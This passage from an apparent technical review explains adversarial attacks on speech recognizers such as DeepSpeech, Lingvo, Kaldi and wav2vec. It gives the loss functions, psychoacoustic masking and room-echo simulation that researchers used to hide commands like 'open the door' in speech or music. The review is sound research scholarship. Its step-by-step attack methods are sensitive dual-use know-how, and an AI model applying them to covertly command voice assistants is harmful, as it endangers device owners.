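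Houdini worked well as an untargeted attack. At the smallest perturbation Cisse and colleagues tried, it caused a word error rate 2.3 times as high as the same attack with the CTC loss. Listeners who had to match a sound to either the original or the altered recording could distinguish only 53.73% of the altered ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Cisse and colleagues also played altered clips to an Android phone, and Google Voice garbled the transcripts of the two they show.

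The targeted attack only partly succeeded. In one recording, the speaker said "a great saint saint Francis Xavier", and the target was the similar-sounding "a green thank saint frenzier". The recognizer transcribed the altered recording as "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". When the target sounded very different from the recording, the transcript was wrong but did not necessarily resemble the target. Cisse and colleagues concluded that targeted attacks "seem to be much more challenging" on speech recognizers than on the vision systems they had also attacked.

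### From a constrained problem to gradient descent

Carlini and Wagner start from the problem they had solved for images, with relative distortion as the measure of size. Clipping keeps every sample within 16 bits. As before, they replace the condition $C(x+\delta)=t$ with a penalty $\ell$:

$$\text{minimise } \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) + c \cdot \ell(x+\delta,\, t).$$

Ideally, the penalty $\ell$ would reach zero exactly when the transcript matches the target. For images, comparing the class scores gives such a penalty, but a speech recognizer has no single output that corresponds to a whole sentence.

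Carlini and Wagner use the CTC loss of the target sentence. It is zero only if the network gives that sentence a probability of 1, so a loss of zero guarantees success. But the attack succeeds well before that. In the example they plot, the transcript is correct once the loss drops below 10. A loss of 10 corresponds to a probability of $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000, which is so small because a sentence's probability involves a product over all its frames. In a three-second clip with 150 frames, an alignment whose symbols each have a probability of 0.935 has a total probability of about $e^{-10}$. After the attack has succeeded, further changes can still lower the CTC loss, so the perturbation can end up larger than necessary.

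The distortion term also causes trouble, because it depends only on the loudest sample of $\delta$. Suppose two samples of $\delta$ are 100 and 99. The gradient pushes the first one down and places no limit on the second, which may rise to 101. In the next step they swap roles, and the search can go back and forth without getting anywhere. Carlini and Wagner had met the same oscillation in their image work. For audio they solve

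$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x+\delta,\, t) \quad \text{such that } \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau.$$

The squared norm pushes every sample towards zero, and the cap $\tau$ limits the peak. The search begins with a loose cap. When it finds a perturbation that works, it lowers the cap and continues from there, until it finds no further solution. In a later version of Carlini and Wagner's code, each success lowers the cap by 20%, or about 2 dB, so three successes roughly halve it. If the perturbation's peak is already below the cap, the code lowers the cap to that peak before applying the 20% cut.

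Each step needs the gradient of the loss with respect to every audio sample. Backpropagation computes this gradient by working back from the CTC loss through the unrolled LSTM, then through the MFCC calculation to the waveform. The later code reimplements the MFCC calculation so that a machine-learning library can differentiate it automatically. The MFCC frames are 512 samples long and start every 320 samples, so most samples belong to one or two frames. The network's input at each time step includes the current frame, the nine before it and the nine after it. One sample can therefore affect the input at about 20 time steps, and the recurrence extends its influence further.

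This overlap makes it important that the attack optimises the whole recording at once. The Sphinx attack finalised each frame before moving to the next. In the DeepSpeech attack, later steps correct changes that help one letter but damage its neighbour. Carlini and Wagner run at most 5,000 steps of Adam, a standard form of gradient descent that adapts its step size.

The optimiser works with fractions, but a 16-bit recording stores whole numbers, and rounding can destroy a finely tuned perturbation. In a talk on the attack, Carlini and Wagner explain that they add a little random noise during the search so that the result still works after rounding.

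### A thousand pairs of recordings and sentences

Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of recorded sentences. For each clip they picked ten wrong transcripts at random, excluding any that the clip could not possibly produce. An attack counted as a success only if DeepSpeech's output matched the chosen transcript exactly.

All 1,000 attacks succeeded, with a mean relative distortion of −31 dB, which corresponds to a perturbation whose peak is 2.8% of the recording's. Carlini and Wagner compare 31 dB to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. Their abstract calls the altered audio "over 99.9% similar" to the original. They probably got this figure by squaring the ratio of the peaks, since $0.028^2$ is about 0.0008.

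The perturbation's peak level varies widely, with a 95% interval from −15 dB to −45 dB, or from 18% of the recording's peak to 0.6%. Carlini and Wagner describe the perturbation as nearly inaudible and invite readers to listen, but they did not run a listening test. Markert, Mirdita and Böttinger (2022), in *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, write that people could hear the noise in many cases. A limit on the peak does not prevent this, because it allows the perturbation to be just as loud during a pause, when there is no speech to cover it.

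Longer target sentences are harder to produce, because each extra character adds about 0.1 dB to the perturbation's peak, so 50 more characters multiply the peak by about 1.8. Longer recordings are easier to attack, and the two effects roughly cancel out, although Carlini and Wagner could not confirm this with statistical significance.

Markert and colleagues repeated the attack on a later version of DeepSpeech, with 40 recordings in each of four conditions. It succeeded every time when the target was about as long as the original sentence, half as long, or the original with a negating word inserted. When the target was supposed to be 50% longer, 39 of the 40 attacks succeeded. The one that failed used a recording of "Poor Alice" and the target "Alexa open the door and shut down alarm".

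Markert and colleagues suggest that such attacks fail when the target contains many sounds missing from the recording. A simpler reason in this case may be that the recording is too short. The target has 39 characters, including a double letter that needs a blank between the two letters, so it takes up at least 40 frames, or 0.8 seconds. A recording of two short words may not last much longer than that.

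Markert and colleagues also attacked a German version of DeepSpeech, with the same success rates. The attack needed fewer steps against the German model in all four conditions, and a significantly quieter perturbation in three of them. They suspect that this is partly because German spelling matches pronunciation more closely. But the German model was trained on only 162 hours of audio, against 1,000 for the English one, and its word error rate was nearly twice as high, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the language from that of the model's quality.

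### A loss that stops once a letter is right

Carlini and Wagner next tried to make the perturbation quieter. They illustrated the weakness of the CTC loss with a recording that the network already transcribes as "ABCX" when the target is "ABCD". Only the last letter has to change, but the CTC loss also falls when the network assigns higher probability to the A, B and C.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Take four frames, so that the only alignment for "ABCD" is one letter per frame. At first, the network gives each of the first three letters a probability of 0.7. In the last frame, it gives 0.6 to X and 0.3 to D. Now compare two perturbations, one that makes the network surer of the first three letters and one that changes the last letter:

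| | A, B and C (each) | D | X | Transcript | CTC loss | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.60 | ABCX | 2.27 | 0.30 |
| First three letters surer | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | ABCX | 1.52 | 0.30 |
| Last letter changed | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.44 | ABCD | 1.85 | 0 |

The CTC loss is lower for the perturbation that fails than for the one that succeeds. The loss is still 1.85 after the last letter has changed, and the optimiser can keep lowering it by altering sounds that were already good enough.

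The last column applies the penalty from Carlini and Wagner's image attack, also called the margin loss, to each frame. For a frame with symbol probabilities $y$ and target symbol $t$, it is

$$\ell(y,t) = \max\Big(\max_{t' \neq t} y_{t'} - y_t,\ 0\Big).$$

In the table, the first three letters contribute nothing from the start. The last contributes $0.6 - 0.3 = 0.3$ at first, and nothing once D overtakes X.

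Carlini and Wagner print this formula with the sign reversed, as $\max(y_t - \max_{t' \neq t} y_{t'},\ 0)$, in both the preprint and the published version. In the example, the printed formula would give zero for the wrong last letter and at least 0.4 for each of the correct ones, so minimising it would make the correct A, B and C less probable and leave the wrong X in place. The intended order is clear from their explanation that the loss stops falling once the target symbol is the most probable. The image version has the right order in their earlier paper and in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review of the field.

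The margin loss needs a target symbol for every frame, so the attacker has to settle on one of the sentence's many alignments. The attack therefore has two stages:

1. Run the attack with the CTC loss until it produces a working adversarial example. Record the most probable symbol in each frame, which gives an alignment $\pi$ that the network can evidently produce from this recording.
2. Keep $\pi$ fixed, start from the perturbation found in the first stage, and solve

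$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + \sum_i c_i \cdot \ell\big(f(x+\delta)^i,\ \pi_i\big) \quad \text{such that } \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) < \tau.$$

Here $f(x+\delta)^i$ is the list of probabilities in frame $i$. Each frame has its own weight $c_i$ because some characters are harder to produce than others. A single weight large enough for the hardest character would be larger than necessary for the easier ones. Carlini and Wagner do not explain how they set the individual weights.

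The second stage lowered the mean distortion from −31 dB to −38 dB, which cut the perturbation's peak from 2.8% to 1.3% of the recording's peak. The choice of loss made a difference of a factor of 2.2 here, compared with a factor of three in their image work.

Part of this gain comes from an easier goal, since the quieter examples are only sure to work against greedy decoding, which takes the top symbol in each frame. With beam search, DeepSpeech often produced something closer to the target than to the original sentence, but not the exact target. The margin loss makes this likely because it is satisfied even when D leads X by only 0.46 to 0.44. Beam search can overturn such a narrow lead by adding up many alignments or by using a language model. To attack a system that uses beam search, an attacker has to accept the louder perturbations of the first stage or require a wider margin.

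### Fast text, music and silence

DeepSpeech outputs one symbol per frame, so it cannot write more than 50 characters per second. That is about twice the rate of conversation, if a five-letter word and the space after it take a quarter of a second. Carlini and Wagner reached this maximum with a mean distortion of −18 dB, or 13% of the recording's peak. At full speed, the attack can skip the first stage, since the only possible alignment is the text itself. (This rules out texts with double letters.)

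In their talk, Carlini and Wagner play a recording of "most of them were staring quietly at the big table". After the attack, DeepSpeech transcribes it as the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, through "the epoch of incredulity", a passage more than three times as long as the original sentence.

The attack also works on recordings that contain no speech. Carlini and Wagner took five-second clips of classical music and made DeepSpeech transcribe them as sentences from Common Voice. This took 20,000 steps, four times the limit used for speech clips, and the mean distortion was −20 dB, or 10% of the music's peak. In one of their demonstrations, DeepSpeech transcribes a few seconds of an altered Bach cello suite as "speech can be embedded in music".

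The attack can also make speech disappear from the transcript. The obvious way is to use an empty sentence as the target, and this works. Carlini and Wagner got slightly better results by accepting either a blank or a space in every frame, since a transcript made up only of spaces is as good as an empty one. The loss for a frame is then

$$\max\Big(\max_{t' \notin \{\text{blank},\, \text{space}\}} y_{t'} \;-\; \max_{t \in \{\text{blank},\, \text{space}\}} y_t,\ 0\Big),$$

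again with the printed sign corrected. With a distortion below −45 dB, or less than 0.6% of the recording's peak, they could silence any phrase. Silence is an easy target because frames in which a blank or a space already leads need no change, and in the other frames it does not matter which of the two takes over.

Carlini and Wagner think this partly explains why longer recordings are easier to attack. A long recording contains many sounds, so an attacker can silence the unneeded ones and keep a sequence already close to the target. With a short recording, the attacker has to create new letters.

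Hiding speech could have a benign use. The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* opens with an imagined device that hums quietly in a corner and stops an intelligence agency from listening in on conversations. The 2018 attack could not do this, because it computes a separate perturbation for each finished recording and does not work through a loudspeaker.

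### Why a single gradient step is not enough

The fast gradient sign method moves every input value by the same amount in the direction the gradient indicates, which takes much less computation than thousands of steps. Carlini and Wagner tried using it to push DeepSpeech's output towards the target sentence, but it did not work.

They show why with a plot of the CTC loss along two straight lines that start at the same recording. One line follows the fast gradient sign direction, and the other leads to an adversarial example that the full attack had found. Near the recording, the loss drops faster along the gradient sign line, as expected, because that direction comes from the slope at the starting point. But the curve soon flattens and stays far above 10, the level at which the transcript becomes correct. Along the other line, the loss falls more slowly at first but continues down to the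 target. The plot covers Euclidean distances up to 3,000. In a three-second clip, a distance of 3,000 would be a typical change of about 14 units per sample on the 16-bit scale.

The second line is as straight as the first, so a single step of the right size and direction would be enough. But the gradient at the original recording does not give that direction, so the optimiser finds it by recomputing the gradient after every small step.

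Carlini and Wagner blame the MFCC calculation and the many LSTM steps, which both make the output a nonlinear function of the waveform. The logarithm in the spectral features alone shows the effect. Suppose a frequency band in one frame has an amplitude of 1, so that its log energy is $\ln 1^2 = 0$, and the perturbation subtracts 3 from that amplitude. The slope at the starting point is 2, so the gradient predicts a log energy of −6. The actual value is $\ln (1-3)^2 = \ln 4$, or about 1.4, so the feature rises instead of falling. The slope is steepest in quiet bands, where a step of a given size also overshoots most easily.

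Carlini and Wagner conclude that linearity does not hold for audio. This seems to conflict with the argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that networks, including LSTMs, are vulnerable because they are nearly linear. However, Carlini and Wagner call their evidence preliminary, and their plot shows a single recording. They also found that a single gradient step can produce untargeted examples, where any wrong transcript counts as a success.

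Results from images suggest that the number of possible answers also matters. In their earlier image paper, Carlini and Wagner tested the single step on ImageNet photographs, which fall into 1,000 classes. It caused every photograph to be misclassified, but it produced a randomly chosen class for only 2% of them. With ten classes, it produced the chosen one for 42% of handwritten digits and 51% of small colour photographs. Taking many small steps raised the ImageNet figure from 2% to 99%. A single step is therefore unreliable for targeted attacks on images too, and a speech recognizer has vastly more than 1,000 possible outputs. The difference between audio and images is thus smaller than the DeepSpeech experiment alone suggests.

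Houdini's difficulties may have a similar cause. Cisse and colleagues had argued that the CTC loss was a poor guide for an attacker, but Carlini and Wagner used that same loss to produce arbitrary sentences. This suggests that the decisive improvement was their long search, which gradually tightened the cap on the perturbation's size. However, the two teams attacked different recognizers, and nobody ran the comparison that would settle the question.

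### What the attacker needs, and what undoes the attack

The attack is white-box because every step uses gradients from inside DeepSpeech. Carlini and Wagner needed about an hour per example on one NVIDIA 1080 Ti graphics card. Working on ten examples at once cut this to a few minutes each, although each example then needed some individual fine-tuning. An hour is acceptable for preparing a file in advance but too slow for altering speech as a person talks. In *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2019) later presented a method that takes minutes.

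The examples are also fragile because the search stops close to the point where the transcript would change back. Adding random noise to each audio sample is enough to remove the target sentence, even at a level that does not affect DeepSpeech's transcripts of ordinary recordings.

An attacker can make the examples withstand such noise by using a louder perturbation. Carlini and Wagner optimised for higher confidence over many random disturbances instead of one fixed recording. The new examples still worked under random noise at −30 dB, but the perturbation was about 10 dB louder, which roughly triples its peak. Starting from the average of −31 dB, this increase would bring the perturbation to about −21 dB, or 9% of the recording's peak.

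MP3 compression is harder to plan for because it involves rounding, which has no useful gradient. At each step, Carlini and Wagner compress the current audio, run DeepSpeech on the result and compute the gradient with respect to the compressed audio. They then apply that gradient to the uncompressed audio as if compression had changed nothing. Individual steps are probably wrong, but the errors average out over many steps. The perturbation must be about 15 dB louder to survive compression, which makes its peak 5.6 times as high and would raise the average to about −16 dB. Carlini and Wagner do not report how many recordings they tested in either experiment or how often the attack succeeded.

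If an attacker plays any of these examples over a loudspeaker and a microphone picks it up, DeepSpeech no longer transcribes it as the target sentence. Carlini and Wagner conceded that this limits the real-world threat to cases where the attacker can pass a file directly to the recognizer. They expected later work to remove the limit, since researchers had already made altered images that still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed. The hidden commands of 2016 had worked over a loudspeaker, but their makers had included the loudspeaker and microphone in the search and did not have to keep the result close to an existing recording.

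## Hiding the perturbation from listeners and playing it in a room

People could often hear the perturbation in the DeepSpeech attack, and the attack stopped working once the sound had passed through a loudspeaker and a microphone. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) addresses both problems and comes close to solving the first. It attacks Lingvo, a Google recognizer in which a stack of LSTM layers encodes the audio and another LSTM generates the text, with attention connecting the two. The attack is white-box and lowers the ordinary cross-entropy loss of the target sentence, because Lingvo does not use CTC.

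### Computing the masking threshold

A loud sound hides quieter sounds at nearby frequencies. MP3 encoders use models of this effect, called auditory masking, to discard parts of a recording that nobody would hear. An attacker can use the same models to find where an added sound would go unheard. The models give a masking threshold for each frequency and moment, and the original recording hides any added sound below that threshold.

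Because the threshold depends only on the original recording, Qin and colleagues compute it once, before the attack starts:

1. Cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples (128 milliseconds) and apply a Fourier transform to each. Convert the power at each frequency to decibels, scaled so that the strongest component is at 96 dB.
2. Find the maskers. These are peaks in the spectrum that a person could hear in silence and that are stronger than anything else within half a Bark. (The Bark scale divides the range of hearing into 24 bands that match the way the ear separates frequencies.)
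3. Calculate how much each masker hides at every other frequency.
4. Add the powers of all these individual thresholds to the threshold in quiet, the faintest level that people can hear when there is no other sound.

For step 3, take a masker with level $P$ at position $b$ on the Bark scale. At a distance of $\Delta$ Barks, it hides sounds up to

$$T = P - 6.025 - 0.275\,b + s(\Delta), \qquad s(\Delta) = \begin{cases} 27\,\Delta & \text{if } \Delta \le 0,\\ \big(-27 + 0.37\max(P-40,\,0)\big)\,\Delta & \text{if } \Delta > 0. \end{cases}$$

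An 80 dB component at 1,000 Hz, or about 8.5 Bark, hides any sound below 71.6 dB at its own frequency. The masking threshold is 59.4 dB one Bark higher, at about 1,170 Hz, and 44.6 dB one Bark lower, at about 850 Hz. So masking extends further upwards in frequency than downwards, and the difference grows as the masker gets louder. At 3,300 Hz this component hides nothing, and only the threshold in quiet applies. That threshold is about −5 dB there, because the ear is most sensitive in that region.

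Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a pure tone. Noise-like sounds mask more strongly than tones, so this assumption makes the threshold conservative. The scaling in step 1 is less certain. Szurley and Kolter (2019) point out in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* that it only approximates the real sound level, which depends on the room and the equipment.

### First reach the target, then hide the perturbation

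The attack adds a penalty for exceeding the threshold to the recognizer's loss for the target sentence $t$:

$$\ell(x,\delta,t) = \ell_{net}\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big) + \alpha\,\ell_\theta(x,\delta), \qquad \ell_\theta = \frac{1}{\lfloor N/2\rfloor+1}\sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor N/2\rfloor} \max\big\{p_\delta(k)-\theta_x(k),\,0\big\}.$$

Here $N$ is the window length, $p_\delta(k)$ is the level of the perturbation at frequency $k$, on the same scale as the recording, and $\theta_x(k)$ is the threshold. Suppose the thresholds at three frequencies are 60, 45 and 20 dB, and the perturbation is at 58, 50 and 10 dB. Only the middle frequency adds to the penalty, by 5 dB. The optimiser gains nothing by making the perturbation quieter at the other two, so it can leave as much energy there as it likes. (In practice Qin and colleagues compare powers instead of decibels, since the logarithm made the gradients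 unstable.)

They found it difficult to minimise this loss directly, because a large perturbation exceeds the threshold almost everywhere and has to be reduced while the attack also steers the transcript. They therefore split the attack into two stages. The first sets $\alpha$ to zero and largely repeats the DeepSpeech attack, with 1,000 steps and a shrinking peak limit that starts at 2,000 units on the 16-bit scale.

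The second stage starts from the resulting perturbation, removes the peak limit and runs for 4,000 steps with the full loss. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0.05. Every 20 steps, if Lingvo outputs the target sentence, $\alpha$ rises by 20%, which penalizes the audible parts of the perturbation more heavily, and every 50 steps, if Lingvo does not, $\alpha$ falls by 20%.

Qin and colleagues attacked 1,000 audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech, a standard collection, each with a target sentence about as long as the original. For example, the target for a recording that mentions a stranger who appears "in the supper room" begins "her regard shifted to the green stalks and leaves". Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 altered recordings exactly as the attack intended, but it transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake.

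### Can people hear it?

Qin and colleagues compared their masked attack with Carlini and Wagner's on 100 of the recordings, with 80 people recruited online, three of whom they excluded for failing control questions. Each participant wore headphones, judged 20 clips or pairs of clips, and could replay them. There were three versions of the experiment, each with its own question:

| Question | Unaltered audio | Masked attack | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
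|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain any noise? (yes) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Which of these two clips sounds more natural? (chose the original) | – | 66% | 82% |
| Are these two clips identical? (yes) | 85% | 76% | 24% |

The question about noise is the closest to a real attack, in which the listener has no original to compare with. The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. Some listeners did notice a difference when they could hear the original. Guessing would give a score of 50% on the question about naturalness, so a score of 66% means that about a third of listeners heard the difference, if the rest guessed. "Imperceptible" is therefore slightly too strong, but the improvement over the earlier attack is large.

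*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) had already used masking against Kaldi, a hybrid recognizer. In a hybrid system, a neural network estimates which speech sounds each frame contains, and an older statistical model searches for the best word sequence. The attack multiplies the gradient at each frequency and moment by a factor between 0 and 1, rather than adding a penalty to the loss. The factor shrinks as the perturbation approaches the threshold, which the perturbation may exceed by a chosen margin. Before searching for a perturbation, Schönherr and colleagues find the alignment of the target sentence that best fits the recording, so that the attack has less to change.

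A larger margin made the attack much more successful. After 500 steps on speech recordings, the word error rate measured against the target sentence was 138% with no margin, 36% with a margin of 20 dB and 11% with 40 dB. With up to 5,000 steps and a margin of 40 dB, 98 of 100 attacks on speech produced the exact target. An attack on ten seconds of audio took less than two minutes on an ordinary processor.

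In a soundproofed room, 22 listeners transcribed original and altered recordings about equally well (word error rates of 12.59% and 12.61%), and none understood the hidden command. In a separate test of sound quality, listeners usually rated the altered clips below the originals but well above clips made without the thresholds. The two teams asked different questions about different recognizers, so their results do not show which method hides a perturbation better.

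### Louder but harder to hear

The component at 1,000 Hz can also make a larger perturbation less audible than a smaller one. It masks an added tone of 59 dB at 1,170 Hz. A tone of 30 dB at 3,300 Hz has only one twenty-eighth of that amplitude, but people would hear it because nothing masks it and it is far above the threshold in quiet. An attack that minimises amplitude would still select the 30 dB tone.

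Szurley and Kolter measured this effect on DeepSpeech. Their attack made it transcribe all 100 recordings as "open the door", both with and without a masking term in the loss. With masking, the average signal-to-noise ratio fell from 27.9 to 24.1 dB, so the perturbation had 2.4 times as much power. But the PESQ score, which predicts how good speech sounds to people on a scale from 0.5 to 4.5, rose from 3.3 to 4.0. Their explanation is that the plain attack spreads a little energy over all frequencies, whereas the masked attack concentrates more energy where the speech covers it.

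Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, found a much larger gap and confirmed it with 25 listeners. Their plain attack had an average SNR of 22.74 dB and their masked attack 7.06 dB, so the masked perturbation had about 37 times the power. Yet listeners called 36% of the masked clips clean, compared with 14% of the plain ones, and judged 44% of the masked clips identical to the original, compared with none of the plain ones. But when asked to pick the original from a pair, they succeeded 80% of the time with either attack.

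Masking can also raise the SNR. In the Kaldi experiments, it raised the SNR from 15.88 dB to as much as 21.76 dB, because scaling down the gradient also shrinks the whole perturbation. Decibel measurements alone therefore cannot rank attacks by audibility, whether they compare peaks or power. They still measure how much the waveform has changed, and the certificates discussed later are stated in terms of that change. But a certificate that covers only small amplitudes may not cover a masked perturbation, even if nobody can hear it.

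### What a room does to the sound

When the attacker's file is played in a room, the loudspeaker and microphone weaken some frequencies and add noise. The microphone's recording also starts at an arbitrary moment, so the recognizer's frames no longer line up with the ones the attacker used. The microphone picks up the direct sound and, slightly later, echoes from the walls and furniture.

A room impulse response, $r$, describes these copies. It is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single click. The recording of any other sound is the convolution of that sound with $r$:

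$$(x * r)(n) = \sum_m x(m)\, r(n-m).$$

Take a room, A, with two echoes. At 16,000 samples per second, one arrives 16 samples late with 0.6 of the direct sound's amplitude, and the other 48 samples late with 0.3. The microphone then records

$$x(n) + 0.6\,x(n-16) + 0.3\,x(n-48).$$

A 500 Hz tone repeats every 32 samples, so both echoes arrive exactly out of step with the direct sound and nearly cancel it: $1 - 0.6 - 0.3 = 0.1$. A 1,000 Hz tone repeats every 16 samples, so both echoes reinforce it: $1 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.9$. In another room, B, the echoes have the same strengths but arrive after 8 and 24 samples:

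| Amplitude at the microphone | 500 Hz | 1,000 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Room A | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| Room B | 1.04 | 0.10 |

Sixteen samples correspond to a detour of only 34 centimetres, so moving the microphone across a table can change these numbers completely.

Suppose a recognizer outputs the target sentence whenever the perturbation reaches it with an amplitude of at least 1 at either frequency. An attacker who knows that the device is in room A needs only a 1,000 Hz tone of amplitude 0.53. In room B this tone arrives with an amplitude of 0.05, and the attack fails. To succeed in both rooms, the attacker has to add a 500 Hz tone of amplitude 0.96. The combined perturbation has 4.3 times the power of the single tone, an increase of about 6 dB.

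An attacker who does not know the room can minimise the average loss over many possible rooms:

$$\text{minimise } \ \mathbb{E}_{r}\Big[\ell_{net}\big(f((x+\delta)*r),\,t\big)\Big] \quad \text{such that } \|\delta\|_\infty < \varepsilon.$$

This is called expectation over transformations. Athalye and colleagues introduced it for images and used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labeled a rifle from almost every angle. At each step, the attacker draws one or more random rooms and computes the gradient through them. The convolution adds little difficulty because it is a weighted sum. If $G(n)$ is the gradient with respect to recorded sample $n$ in room A, the gradient for sample $m$ of the attacker's file is $G(m) + 0.6\,G(m+16) + 0.3\,G(m+48)$.

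### Success in simulated rooms

Qin and colleagues generated 1,000 random simulated rooms for building the attack and 100 others for testing it. They first found a perturbation that worked in one random room. Then they raised its peak limit by 300 units and kept optimising until it worked in ten random rooms at once. On 100 recordings, the attack produced the exact target in 63% of tests in the new rooms. Raising the limit by 400 units increased this to 65%. None of the Carlini and Wagner examples or the masked examples from the first experiment worked in the new rooms. The simulated echoes were severe enough that Lingvo transcribed only 31% of ordinary recordings perfectly.

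They then tried to hide these louder perturbations. They could keep using the threshold of the original recording because echoes change the speech and the perturbation by roughly the same factor at each frequency. In room A, for instance, both nearly double at 1,000 Hz, so speech that covered the perturbation in the file still covers it in the room.

With the masking penalty, the success rate fell to about 50%. For 19% of the recordings, adding the penalty ruined the attack's robustness altogether. If the success rate leaves those out, as the paper's wording suggests, the overall rate is nearer 40%. Even with the penalty, 83% of listeners heard noise, compared with 6% for unaltered clips in the same test and 100% for the room attack without masking. Qin and colleagues also acknowledge that their examples "do not play fully over-the-air", although they work in simulation.

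### Songs through real loudspeakers

Attacks had already worked through real loudspeakers, but with short commands and much louder perturbations. In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid commands such as "Echo open the front door" in songs and attacked Kaldi. When they passed the files straight to the recognizer, every command worked, with SNRs between 14 and 18.6 dB. For playback, they added random noise during the search to stand in for the distortions of the loudspeaker and microphone, but they did not model echoes.

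They tested two commands in a meeting room, with an iPhone 1.5 metres from the loudspeaker, and fed the phone's recordings to Kaldi. Success ranged from 60% to 96% depending on the loudspeaker, measured as the percentage of words recognized correctly rather than whole commands. The SNR was below 2 dB, so the perturbation had around 70% of the song's power. About 65% of survey participants noticed something abnormal in these songs. Many blamed the loudspeaker or thought the song sounded like a radio, and nobody identified the command.

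Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, did the same for DeepSpeech but also modelled echoes. They averaged the loss over impulse responses recorded in real rooms, drawn from a collection of 615. They also added white noise and restricted the perturbation to 1,000 to 4,000 Hz, the range their equipment distorted least. They hid "hello world", "open the door" and "ok google" in four-second clips of a Bach cello suite and a pop song. For all six combinations of phrase and clip, they found a version that DeepSpeech transcribed as the hidden phrase in ten out of ten playbacks, both from a loudspeaker half a metre away and over FM radio.

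The SNRs ranged from 13.4 dB down to 0.2 dB, where the perturbation has almost as much power as the music. Averaging over rooms allowed a much quieter perturbation. Without the impulse responses, "hello world" still worked from the loudspeaker, but at an SNR of about −4 dB, compared with 9.3 and 11.8 dB for the full method. Of the 25 people who listened to each clip, between 32% and 56% heard something abnormal. None of them made out the phrase, and even with eight phrases to choose from, no more than two people per clip picked the right one.

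The 100% success rate depends on how Yakura and Sakuma selected the versions they reported, though. For each attack, they played each of 500 intermediate versions ten times in a quiet room, which took more than 18 hours per combination, and reported the quietest version that always worked. An attacker without access to the victim's room could not select a version this way.

Later experiments without that advantage did much worse. *IMPERIO* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2019) computed attacks on Kaldi using only simulated rooms, then played them in real ones. Under the best conditions, 5 of 20 recordings produced the exact target. When the attack also used hearing thresholds to hide the perturbation, at most 2 did. One attack worked even with the loudspeaker outside an office and the door open.

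Ettenhofer and colleagues had even less success. In simulation, their room-trained attacks had word error rates of 37% without masking and 26% with it. In a small office, with the loudspeaker 50 centimetres from the microphone, the rates were about 95% to 97%, and no playback gave the exact target. They suspect that their simulation left out the distortions of the loudspeaker and the microphone. Results improved when they matched the simulated reverberation time (how long a sound takes to fade by 60 dB) to that of the office, and "Please open the door" then worked in 8.4% of playbacks. In Schönherr and colleagues' earlier *IMPERIO* experiments, however, simulating rooms similar to the real one raised the word error rate on speech from 42% to 65%, so it is unclear how much an attacker gains from knowing the room.

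### The 2026 attack on wav2vec

Protopopov (2026) combined most of these ideas in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*. The attack was against wav2vec 2.0, an attention-based recognizer, and again used CTC as the loss for the target sentence. Protopopov simulated more than 700 variants of a furnished room and used all of them at every step. A filter imitated the loudspeaker and the microphone, and random stretches of silence around the clip shifted it relative to the recognizer's frames. The loss also included a masking penalty with weight $\lambda$, which started at 0 and was raised each time the attack produced the exact target sentence in all the simulated rooms.

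For the real test, a small portable loudspeaker played each attack ten times to a laptop's microphone:

| Simulated during the search | $\lambda$ | Exact target | WER | Hours to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 | 0% | 44% | 1.0 |
| Everything | 0.15 | 40% | 9% | 11.5 |
| No device filter | 0.15 | 20% | 20% | 8.2 |
| No time shifts | 0.15 | 10% | 24% | 5.0 |
| No room echoes | 0.15 | 0% | 87% | 1.1 |

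Room echoes were clearly the most important part of the simulation. Masking made the attack more reliable, although Protopopov had expected the reverse because the penalty restricts the perturbation. The improvement is probably not just luck in ten playbacks, since masking also sharply reduced the word error rate when the search omitted the device filter or the time shifts.

But masking may not be the cause. With $\lambda = 0$, the search stopped as soon as the attack succeeded in all the simulated rooms, when the target sentence may have only barely outscored other transcriptions. Reaching $\lambda = 0.15$ took more than ten times as long, and throughout that time the perturbation had to keep working under new random shifts. The extra training alone could explain the improvement. Protopopov does not report running the attack without masking for the same 11.5 hours, which would test this.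 Masking reduced success for Qin and colleagues and in the IMPERIO experiments. It helped in Ettenhofer's simulation, but the masked perturbations there were also far louder, with an SNR of 3.6 dB instead of 15.6 dB.

The attack was still audible as noise at $\lambda = 0.15$, although less so than before. Protopopov had planned to increase $\lambda$ to 1, but the number of steps needed grew exponentially with $\lambda$, and 10,000 steps took just over two days on the available graphics card. The search therefore ended long before the perturbation became inaudible.

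### Why a hidden command is still hard to play

A perturbation that only just works when the file is fed directly to the recognizer can stay under the masking threshold. One that has to work despite many different echoes needs more power, which makes it harder to keep under the threshold. None of these experiments produced a whole adversarial sentence that both worked reliably in an unfamiliar real room and was indistinguishable from clean audio to listeners.

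Each part of the problem is easier to solve alone. Listeners tolerate more noise in music, and an attacker with a short command can repeat it several times in one song. It is even easier to attack if the only goal is to make the transcript wrong. Cisse and colleagues did this in 2017 by playing altered clips to a phone.

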